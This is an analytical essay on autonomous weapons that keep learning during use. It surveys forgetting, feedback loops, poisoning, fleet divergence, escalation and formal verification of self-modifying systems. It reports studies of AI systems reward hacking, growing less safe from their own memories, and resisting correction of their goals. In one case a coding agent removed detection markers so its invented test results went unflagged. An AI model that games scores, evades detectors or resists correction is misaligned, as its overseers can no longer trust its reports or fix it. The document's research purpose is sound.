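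Russia has a similar cycle. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* reports that Russia tests changes to its Geran attack drone in combat and puts the successful ones into production within weeks. Russia's defence ministry has also given drone developers access to combat flight data for AI training, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset for AI Training*.

Whether retraining is fast enough depends on how often the enemy changes something that matters to the model. Suppose this happens every T days, and people need d days to field a tested update. As long as d is smaller than T,

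share of time the model is out of date = d / T

If the enemy makes such a change every eight weeks and an update takes seven days, the model is out of date for 7 days in every 56, or 12.5% of the time. If the changes come every ten days, it is out of date 70% of the time. If they come every five days, each update is obsolete before it arrives.

Online learning would not reduce d to zero. The munition would need enough examples of the new netting and feedback on which of its identifications were right. In two hours it might detect three or four vehicles, and it would get no data on the result of its own attack. Engineers with recordings from a thousand flights can pool them and ask an analyst which vehicles were inflatable, but a drone without an antenna sends no recordings back.

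Retraining is too slow when the enemy changes its behaviour during a mission. If ten munitions are in the air and the radar crews alter their pulses after the first dive, the other nine need a new response within minutes. If engineers foresaw the change, they could have built in a tested response, like the Supercam's evasive manoeuvre. The munitions would need to learn only if nobody foresaw the change, and then they would have very little data to learn from.

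The case for online learning is stronger for a machine that spends a long time out of contact, such as an underwater vehicle on patrol for several weeks. It could not receive a new model, but it might collect enough experience to improve its own. Retraining also does little for a fault in a single machine. If shrapnel bends a drone's wing, a controller that learns from the drone's own movements might help it fly straight within seconds, but a new version for the whole fleet won't. The army could allow that kind of learning and still keep the model that selects targets frozen.

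## How can learning undo behaviour that was already tested?

A drone that relearns how to fly with a bent wing should still recognise targets exactly as it did in its trials. This is easy to arrange if flying and recognition use separate models. Within a single model, the same parameters serve many situations, so an update prompted by one situation can change what the machine does in others. Experiments with simulators, image classifiers and language models have shown several ways this happens. None of the experiments used weapons, and some of their results carry over to weapons better than others.

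### New learning overwrites old

When a model loses an old skill by learning a new one, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the munition meets a new enemy radar and updates itself to recognise it. Each training step shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on the new radar. For a small step, the error on an older radar changes by roughly

change in old error ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

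Here η (eta) is the size of the step, and the gradients g_old and g_new list how steeply each error rises as each parameter increases. The product in brackets is positive when the two lists mostly agree, and learning the new radar then also improves recognition of the old one. If they mostly disagree, learning the new radar makes the munition worse at recognising the old one. Training doesn't correct this, because the old radar is no longer in the data.

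Even a small change in a task can make a learning program forget what it learned earlier. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) had three learning programs practise parking a simulated car. The programs started with perpendicular bays, then moved to bays angled at 25°, bays angled at 50°, and finally parallel parking, with 500,000 steps of practice on each. Only the angle of the bays changed. Two of the programs lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking soon after the first switch. The third stored its last million steps of experience and kept training on them. It retained the skill until about step 1,250,000, when newer experience had replaced roughly half of what it had stored from the perpendicular bays.

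When the four layouts came up in random order, all three programs did about as well on each as programs that had practised only that one. They had room for all four skills, so the order of practice caused the loss. Programs that began with parallel parking, the hardest layout, also did worse on the later ones. Two munitions that met the same enemies in different orders might therefore end up behaving differently.

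One standard remedy adds a penalty for moving parameters that old skills depend on:

penalty = (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much that task depends on it, and λ (lambda) sets the overall strength. The penalty works like a set of springs that pull important parameters back to their old values. It helped only a little with parking. On a scale where −1 means the complete loss of skills once mastered, one program scored −0.904 without the penalty and −0.764 with the best setting. If the springs are too stiff, the program can't learn the new task.

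Replaying old data worked better. An army could load each munition with recordings from its trials and mix them into every update, but this would protect the munition's behaviour only in the recorded situations. An enemy who captured a munition might also be able to read the recordings.

A system can learn new things and forget very little. Karantaidis, Pantsios and colleagues (2024), funded by the European Defence Fund, built *IncSAR*, which identifies targets in radar images. It trains two networks on the first few types of target and then freezes them. For each new type, it stores a typical pattern of features, so most of what the system has learned doesn't change. Its accuracy averaged 99.63% and dropped by only 0.33% as new types were added. But people supplied the new types in orderly, correctly labelled batches that the system could go over many times, which is closer to retraining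 between missions than to learning during one.

Retraining can also narrow a weapon's abilities. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that a weapon trained on many landscapes but repeatedly tuned for one may get worse in the others. An army that field-tests the weapon only in temperate Europe may not notice the decline until it sends the weapon to the tropics.

### The weapon's own choices decide what it learns from

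Engineers choose what the weapon sees in a trial, but in the field much of its data depends on where it flies and what it attacks. Suppose enemy radars are equally common in the north and south of the search square, and a reusable munition finds one on half of its flights to either side. On its first flight north it finds a radar, and on its first flight south it doesn't. If it then always goes where its success rate has been higher, it will never go south again. After 20 more flights, it will have found about 11 radars in the north and none in the south. An analyst who saw only this record might conclude that the enemy avoids the south.

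*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes the same problem in software that decides where to send patrols. Officers discover crime only in the neighbourhoods they visit, and their discoveries can lead the software to send them back. Engineers can often break such loops by making a system try other options at random. A munition could search the south at random if it used some extra fuel, but no army could let it attack at random to learn which objects were targets.

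A model that learns from its own answers can also reinforce its mistakes. Nobody labels a munition's sensor data in flight, so the simplest substitute is to treat the model's best guesses as correct. If the model classifies a weather radar as an enemy radar and learns from that guess, it will be more confident that the next weather radar is an enemy radar too.

Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a classifier that sorts images into 1,000 categories and learns from its own guesses. The images were spoiled by noise, blur or bad weather. When the categories were balanced, learning cut the error rate from 55.8% to 38.1%. The researchers then drew about 84% of the images from just 50 categories and kept changing which 50. The error rate averaged 47.5% with slow learning and 86.8% with fast learning, and two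 of the three fast runs collapsed. After the fast runs, the classifier also got an average of 76.4% of clean images wrong, compared with 17.4% after the slow runs.

Battlefields are lopsided too, since a munition may pass hundreds of lorries for every radar. An army that wanted the weapon to adapt within minutes would also want fast learning, the setting that failed. Amar and Lindenbaum prevented the collapse by pushing the model's recent guesses towards an even spread across categories, which brought the error rate under fast learning down to 48.1%. The same correction made the results slightly worse with slow learning. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) instead proposes resetting parts of a model when its guesses become too concentrated.

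### Learning what scores well

A weapon that learns from rewards needs a score, and the score may not measure what the army wants. For example, a munition that attacks radars cannot easily tell whether it has destroyed one, but it can detect that the radar has stopped transmitting. If it is rewarded whenever that happens, a reusable munition might learn to fly low over radars because their crews switch them off when it does. It would then score well on every flight without destroying anything.

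Researchers call this reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns points for covering users on the ground, and hovers near them while its battery runs dangerously low. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes a score that measures the wrong thing from a loophole in the environment, such as a software bug. If the munition's software recorded a kill whenever the camera lost sight of a vehicle, the munition might learn to fly into smoke. Fixing the bug would solve that problem but wouldn't fix a score that rewards silence.

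Testers may notice such tricks if the agent learns them before fielding, but an agent that keeps learning afterwards may develop one long after its last test. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent, built on a language model, that could act on requests and remember how customers had rated it. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds of simulated conversations, so a test at that point would have found nothing wrong. In the next ten rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

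That run used only ten test questions at a time, so the exact moment of collapse is uncertain. In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in which past success pointed towards a bad decision. In one, a medical agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. Leading models, including GPT-5, made the bad decision in more than 60% of cases when they had memories of past success, and never without them. The researchers designed the cases to mislead, so this figure doesn't measure how often memory would mislead the models in ordinary use.

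### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write code with security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the model then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. For instance, it told users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

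Other narrow subjects can cause it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Meta's Llama 3.3 from 0% to 40.7%. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a harmful persona that the model had learned from its original data. Others think the model infers bad intent from the examples, or that the training process itself is responsible.

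The size of the effect varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 data sets and measured how far each model's rate of misbehaviour moved from its original level (0) towards the worst possible level (1). The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Ministral also became less capable, which may account for some of its score. Qwen may have changed so little because the training method applied to fewer of its parts. Models trained on the same questions with good answers hardly changed, so the bad answers seem to have caused the shift.

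These results also show how a regression test can miss a change. The usual test for emergent misalignment has eight questions and produces a single score. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models with identical scores, and in 68% of these pairs the shift in at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, even though they had become more discriminatory.

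A test can also use the wrong kind of input. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) used 1,500 photographs of faces paired with racist answers to train a small model that handles both images and text. They then asked it about unrelated pictures and scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for harm. The average rose from 1.4 to 70.7. On questions without pictures, the average was 41.2, so a text-only test would have underestimated the damage.

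Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. In their experiment, 40 examples of good financial advice seemed to correct a misaligned model, and it stayed well behaved even when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the bad advice made the model misbehave as before. This makes the effect look less like a general law, but it hardly helps a tester, who would have to know which superficial features matter.

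Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal signals before the narrow training could help predict which of its answers would go wrong afterwards. If this holds more widely, testers could focus on where failures are most likely.

### Agents that update themselves

People chose the harmful training data in those experiments, but agents that update themselves can become less safe without any. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent solve ordinary programming problems for three rounds and save the strategies that worked. In another experiment, software rearranged the steps by which an agent wrote code and kept whichever arrangement performed best. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven language models memories of harmless tasks, either on the web or in a household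 simulator.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Order of working steps (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Memory of web tasks, GPT-4o (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful web tasks carried out | 37.0% | 50.0% |
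| Memory of household tasks, GPT-4o (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful household tasks carried out | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Memory of household tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful household tasks carried out | 30.1% | 39.0% |

All seven of Zhao and colleagues' models became less safe on every test, although their parameters never changed. The researchers traced this to the content of the memories, which mostly recorded how to complete tasks. A memory of lighting a stove, for example, doesn't show an agent when to leave it off. To test whether a longer prompt alone caused the decline, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web tasks, compared with 51% when it used memories it had accumulated while working.

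Some of the decline in safety came from the agent becoming more competent. In 18% to 39% of the household cases that went from safe to unsafe, the memory had mainly helped the agent put its answer in a usable format. Without the memory, the agent had been safe only because it failed at the task.

Changes to a model's parameters had a similar effect, but the effect built up more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested language models that had trained themselves on problems of their own making. Although the training included no explicitly harmful material, all of the models became less safe. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

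Agents can also act unsafely when they write and reuse their own software tools. In Shao and colleagues' tests, they did so in 65.5% of cases on average, either because the tool was flawed or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. There is no earlier figure to compare this with, so it doesn't show that the agents became less safe.

### Which results apply to weapons?

Forgetting and feedback loops probably transfer best to weapons, because they don't depend on language or on any general notion of good behaviour. Forgetting requires only that old and new skills share parameters and that the old data are missing from the update, which could easily be true of a target classifier. Feedback loops require a system whose actions or guesses shape its later training. Reward hacking also requires a score that the weapon can raise without doing what its commander wants.

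The results on emergent misalignment and refusals are harder to apply to the munition, because its classifier has no persona, does not follow written instructions and has never refused a request. They would apply only if a weapon used a general-purpose model that interprets orders, influences attacks and keeps learning from its missions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list one military language model, Defense Llama, which Scale AI has demonstrated for command and targeting work, but that does not show that it learns in use or controls a weapon.

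The finding on harmless memories may be closer to the munition's situation. If the munition saved only its successful attacks, it would have many examples of how to attack and none of correctly holding back. We don't know whether this would make it attack more readily, but engineers could test that in a simulator.

Colijn and Podar (2025) conclude in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people cannot reliably control such weapons. Their white paper lists nine risks and illustrates several with invented scenarios. In one, a weapon rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire attacks building sites and fireworks. In another, a weapon that learns during a war starts by attacking enemy supplies and moves on to bridges and power stations. The paper contains no experiments. It shows that these failures are conceivable and that researchers have studied similar ones in other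 kinds of AI, but not how likely they are in a weapon.

Colijn and Podar claim that a learning system can exploit its score, and Shao and colleagues' refund experiment supports this. Their paper gives less support for its claim that a weapon might resist being switched off, or behave well only while people test it. The weapon would have to represent its own shutdown or testing in some way and act on that, and the paper offers no evidence that any weapon does. The "degradation" it describes happens when people fail to retrain a model while the world changes, which is an argument for updating weapons. Colijn and Podar also write that automated weapons need machine learning to deliver their promised precision, but Harpy finds radars by fixed rules.

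Their strongest point is that testers "cannot measure what we do not know to measure". This is a good reason to distrust a clean test record, particularly if the weapon has changed since it was tested. But a simple limit, such as a boundary on a map, may hold even if nobody can predict what the weapon will do inside it, so it doesn't follow that every such weapon is uncontrollable.

### The enemy as a source of training data

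A weapon that learns in battle gets much of its data from an enemy that wants it to fail. The enemy decides which vehicles the weapon sees, what signals they send and how they react to an attack, and can stage all of this without access to the weapon's software.

An enemy can deceive a frozen weapon too, but the deception lasts only as long as the decoy does, because the next munition has the same parameters as before. If a weapon learns from the decoy, the effect can outlast the decoy and change how the weapon treats real objects. The enemy might teach it to ignore a real radar or, much worse, to associate something civilian with a successful attack. Researchers call training data corrupted in this way "poisoned".

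Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, tested a close equivalent of this problem in language agents that save useful procedures as skills. Each agent worked through 21 tasks, nine of them hostile. The attacker could influence the saved skills only through what the agent experienced. For the last three tasks, which were harmless, the agent started afresh with only its saved skills. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 then caused harm during the harmless tasks.

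Learning also made the agents better at harmless work in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a buyer who looked only at usefulness might have approved many of the unsafe ones. One agent did harm in 21.3% of its final tasks, even though the tasks themselves were harmless. Checking each skill both when the agent saved it and when it reused it cut that rate to 4.0%.

Later training on good data may not undo the damage from bad data. According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), poisoned tests can leave coding agents with unsafe instructions that persist in their successors, even after those successors have learned from clean tasks. In Gulati and Raval's experiment, misalignment rose sharply even when only a tenth of the training examples were harmful.

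An enemy trying to poison the weapon's learning would still have to guess what it learns from, and might not see the result for weeks. If each munition destroys itself on its first flight and shares nothing, the enemy has little to poison. The same staged data can also corrupt retraining at a base, but analysts there can compare recordings with other intelligence and discard the suspicious ones before the next version flies.

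Learning may protect a weapon against tricks the enemy has rehearsed on a captured copy, but it also gives the enemy a way to change the weapon itself.

### From one weapon to a fleet

If a hundred munitions each learn from their own flights, their average performance is a poor guide to the worst of them. Suppose 95 of them get 2 percentage points better at telling enemy radars from civilian ones, and the other five get 30 points worse. The average still rises by 0.4 points. If the army tests ten munitions chosen at random, it has a 58% chance of missing all five that got worse.

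This pattern occurs in practice, at least in software agents. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that severe losses of ability tended to be concentrated in a few of the agents' development paths, so average performance could improve while some agents failed badly. Checking updates before accepting them made failures rarer, but the checks' verdicts matched performance on new tasks only about 56% of the time.

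If the munitions shared what they learned, they would stay alike, but one bad lesson could then reach all of them. Agents can also pick up bad habits by imitation. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that in groups of language agents, rule-breaking that succeeds can spread from one agent to the others.

A failure at the trading firm Knight Capital shows how quickly software running on several machines can go wrong, even when no learning is involved. On 1 August 2012 the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, a technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that routed the firm's trades. Orders meant for the new software triggered disused code on the eighth, which sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers,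 which made things worse because those servers had the old code too.

The trouble began because one of the eight machines differed from the rest, and it grew when they were all made the same. Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version is sound. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point about agents. If the rule is to keep the current version whenever a replacement fails, an agent can keep running with a fault that tests have already found.

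### Escalation between learning systems

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, extends this worry to encounters between armies in *Army of None* (2018). He argues that rival autonomous systems may interact in ways that neither side has tested, because neither has the other's software. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9% within minutes, before they largely recovered. Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war", which no outside authority could halt the way an exchange can halt trading.

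Simmons-Edler and colleagues give a smaller example, in which an armed system on border patrol mistakes warning shots for an attack and fires back. People could die without anyone on either side having decided to start a fight. Their example is hypothetical, and Scharre's argument also rests largely on analogy.

The analogy with markets is loose in places. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, while a munition takes minutes to arrive and has one warhead. The comparison fits missile defence or cyberattacks better. Governments also have strong reasons to hold back weapons that might start a war by accident, and their leaders can refuse to treat a clash between machines as a cause for war. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an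 uncrewed aircraft. But that drone was unarmed and had killed nobody, and leaders would find such restraint harder after a machine had killed their soldiers.

Learning strengthens Scharre's argument about untested interactions. An army might rehearse its munition against a good simulation of the enemy's air defences, but the rehearsal would go out of date if either system learned. Suppose the air defence learns to fire at more distant aircraft because it lost several radars by waiting. The munition learns to dive at the first signal because munitions that waited were shot down. Each change is a reasonable response to the other side. After several rounds, both systems would attack sooner and on less evidence than they did in trials.

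## Can a system that rewrites itself be proved to keep its limits?

One way to stop a weapon's behaviour from shifting like this would be to let it make only changes it has first proved safe. Unlike a test, which samples some situations, a proof covers every situation its assumptions allow. For example, the munition could change its search pattern after a flight only if it had proved that the new version would never dive outside the square. Otherwise, it would keep its current version.

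### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The program starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own starting code, what people know about the environment, and the goal, which takes the form of a number called utility. It systematically generates pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a proof about it. It stops when a proof ends in this statement:

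u(run the rewrite now) > u(keep the current program and go on searching)

Here u is the machine's expected utility over the rest of its life. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher. Because "go on searching" includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, a rewrite has to beat those as well. Schmidhuber proves that any change the machine accepts is the best one available in this sense, provided the axioms don't contradict each other. The machine can change its goal, but only if the new goal is provably better according to the old one.

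A Gödel machine proves that a rewrite raises expected utility, but that does not guarantee that a weapon will keep its limits. If the utility function values destroying a radar more than obeying an order to stay within a permitted area, a rewrite that lets the munition attack outside that area might raise expected utility. To guarantee the limit, the weapon's designers would have to require a proof of invariance, which shows that the rewritten munition takes no forbidden action in any situation.

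Any such proof also depends on its axioms. The axioms can allow for uncertainty, but someone has to write down what the environment might do, and nobody can do that reliably for an enemy. It is easier to prove that the munition stays inside the search square, because that depends mostly on its own position and commands. Even then, the proof would be about the position the munition calculates, so an enemy could use false GPS signals to draw it out of the square without contradicting the proof.

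### What Rice's theorem rules out

The theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953 is narrower than the claim people sometimes take from it, that nobody can verify what a program will do.

No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever order a dive outside the square. For any program P, one can write another program, Q, that runs P with its outputs disconnected from the controls and orders the forbidden dive if P finishes. Q breaks the limit exactly when P finishes, so a checker that worked on every program could be used to determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice showed that the same problem affects every property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none has.

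The theorem therefore rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. People can still prove properties of a particular program. They can also build a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". An army could then reject every update the checker can't settle, which would lose some good updates but wouldn't let a bad one through.

Rice's theorem also concerns programs with no limit on memory or running time. A classifier of fixed size takes in a fixed number of readings, does a fixed number of calculations and stops, so in principle someone could check every input. Schmidhuber similarly argues that the infinite classes of programs in Rice's theorem don't matter to a machine that will encounter a limited number of events in its lifetime. But checking every input is impractical, because even an image of 100 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, can take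 about 10²⁴⁰ forms.

He accepts another limit, which comes from Gödel's work. Some rewrites would improve the machine but can't be proved to do so, and the machine has to ignore them. For a weapon this would be inconvenient but not dangerous, since the weapon would stay as it was.

### Trusting a successor

The problem is harder if the new version will go on rewriting itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The simplest design runs into what they call the Löbian obstacle, named after a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

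Suppose version 1 of the munition's software takes an action only if it has proved from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to install version 2, which runs faster but follows the same rule with the same axioms. Version 1 can't check each of version 2's future actions, because they depend on situations that haven't come up yet. It has to argue in general terms that version 2 will act only when T proves an action safe, and that the action will therefore be safe. This requires the following principle, for any statement S that version 2 might prove:

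if T proves S, then S is true

Version 1 has to use the theory T to prove that any statement T proves is true. Löb showed that T can prove this only for statements it already proves.

To see why, suppose T proves the principle for some S, and add "S is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove S. But if T does not prove S, adding "S is false" causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory also proves its own consistency. Gödel had shown that a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Adding "S is false" must therefore lead to a contradiction, which means that T proves S.

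If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would therefore prove every statement, including "this dive is safe" for every possible dive. So version 1 can't approve version 2 in this way, even though both reason in exactly the same way. This also casts doubt on Schmidhuber's claim that a proof in favour of one rewrite covers all the later ones. If the rewritten machine will act on proofs it hasn't found yet, the current machine has to rely on those proofs in advance.

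One way round the obstacle is for each version to use weaker axioms than the one before. A version can approve its successor if its own axioms include the assumption that the successor's axioms are sound. But each generation has one fewer of these assumptions than the last, so a munition that began with 100 and rewrote itself ten times per flight would have none left after ten flights.

Agents could also reason with probabilities instead of requiring proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to such agents. They sketch basic proofs that some expected-utility maximisers will keep their properties from one version to the next. For a weapon, small risks could still add up. If each of 1,000 rewrites had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking a limit, the limit would have only about a 37% chance of surviving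 them all.

An army could avoid the problem by using a separate checker that no update can alter. If the checker examines every new version before that version runs, no version has to verify its successor's reasoning. People still have to trust the checker, but they can inspect it just once. The system could never improve the checker, though an army would probably not want it to.

### Will a system protect its own goal?

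In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would keep its goal without an outside checker. The system has a reason to protect the goal from change, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system still pursue it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and its own policy or goal for the next step. The outcome depends on how the agent scores such a change.

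| Agent | How it scores a change to itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterwards | Adopts a goal that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, as if its later choices would stay the same | Is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its current goal, allowing for how the changed version would act | Makes only harmless changes |

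Their example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that always gives the top score of 1. Suppose honest play earns 0.3 per move on average, and each move counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Honest play is then worth a total of 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, and the new goal is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The hedonistic program makes the change. The realistic program works out that it would play badly afterwards and earn perhaps 0.05 per move by the old goal, or 0.5 in total, so it keeps the old goal.

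Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already described an agent that would not alter its goal, but that agent changed itself only if it strictly gained by doing so. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal realistic agent makes only harmless changes, even when it is indifferent between two options. Their proof assumes that the agent chooses perfectly and knows what each change will do to it. No known weapon comes close to meeting these assumptions.

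A 2016 post on the University of Oxford's politics blog warned that a learning weapon that can change its sub-goals might one day change its goals too. Everitt and colleagues found that a realistic agent would have no reason to do this, but an ignorant one could do it by accident.

But a stable goal doesn't make a system's actions predictable. A good chess program always has the goal of winning, but a weaker player can't foresee its moves. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a rule that determines an agent's next action from everything it has experienced, so a program that learns by a fixed rule counts as unmodified even if it acts differently every day. The munition that learned to fly low over radars so that their crews would switch them off changed its route and height but kept the same goal.

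If the goal is wrong, its stability makes it harder to correct. Engineers who realised that a radar can fall silent without being destroyed would want to correct the munition's goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist such a correction, because the corrected version would do worse by the current goal. Their theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the evidence it uses to score itself. A munition could fly into smoke to lose sight of a vehicle, and so record a kill, without altering its goal. Only a weapon with a planner able to reason about changes to itself could resist correction for the reason Everitt and colleagues give, and the munition's classifier has no such planner.

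### Replacing proof with testing

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. Their system tests its changes instead. It begins with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent attempts a set of programming problems. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

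After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test that requires changes to existing software, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents built a tool that replaced one passage of a file instead of the whole file, and they began to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best. The language model did not change, and the agents had no control over the procedure that selected and tested them.

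Performance dropped twice in the lineage that produced the best SWE-bench agent. A bad version does little harm on an isolated computer. A weapon that improved itself in the same way would need a place to test bad versions safely.

In a separate run, the researchers used the system to correct a fault in the language model, which sometimes claimed to have run software tests when it hadn't. The agent's code added markers to its records whenever the model actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the researchers knew it had invented the result. One agent earned the perfect score of 2.0 after two changes by removing the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the researchers' detector no longer flagged them. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating. The researchers had hidden the scoring code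 from the agents, and they found that cheating was more common when the code was visible.

Because the archive keeps every version, the researchers could trace the cheating to the lines of code responsible. Requiring proof would not necessarily have prevented the cheating. If the goal is a high score and removing the markers raises the score, a Gödel machine might prove that removing them is an improvement.

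Some other systems have fewer fixed parts. Two of them, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. In a weapon, such changes during a task would be online learning.

### What people can prove today

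Proof works best for ordinary software whose requirements people can state exactly. Until recently, such proofs took a great deal of labour. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core whose 8,700 lines of code required 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years of work.

AI made such proofs much easier to produce in 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model took 11 days in September to write a 13-million-line, computer-checked proof of the theorem. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной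 верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report by the Russian site OpenNET. Claude also found hundreds of bugs and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data-compression program, meets its written standard.

People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a small, separately verified program checks the proof and rejects it if any step is invalid. But a proof covers only the property and conditions it states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the library proofs apply to 239 particular ways of running the code, with inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of one type of computer. They show that the programs won't crash under those conditions, but they don't show that the programs do what their users want.

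*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) urges people to review specifications carefully, especially if AI writes both the specifications and the proofs. An AI could satisfy the rule "never dive outside the square" by defining the square as the whole planet.

The code that compares the munition's position with the square, checks the clock and counts attacks could be short and exact. Engineers could probably prove it correct and repeat the proof after each software update. The same code could serve as a runtime monitor, which overrides the rest of the system when the munition is about to break a limit.

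A trained network is harder to verify because its behaviour depends on its parameters, and these change with every update. Suppose a tiny flight controller takes two sensor readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and uses them to set the aircraft's bank angle in degrees:

h₁ = max(0, 2a − b), h₂ = max(0, a + b), angle = 10h₁ + 5h₂

The fixed property is that the angle must never exceed 30°. Neither h₁ nor h₂ can be more than 2, so the angle can't be more than 10 × 2 + 5 × 2 = 30°. This calculation covers every possible pair of readings.

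If the controller learns and the 10 becomes 11, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 32°. This doesn't show that the controller can exceed the limit, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be 2 at the same time. A verifier can get a tighter bound by checking two cases. If b is at most 0.5, then h₂ is at most 1.5 and the angle is at most 29.5°. If b is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at most 1.5 and the angle is at most 26.5°. The updated controller passes because the angle stays within the limit in both cases.

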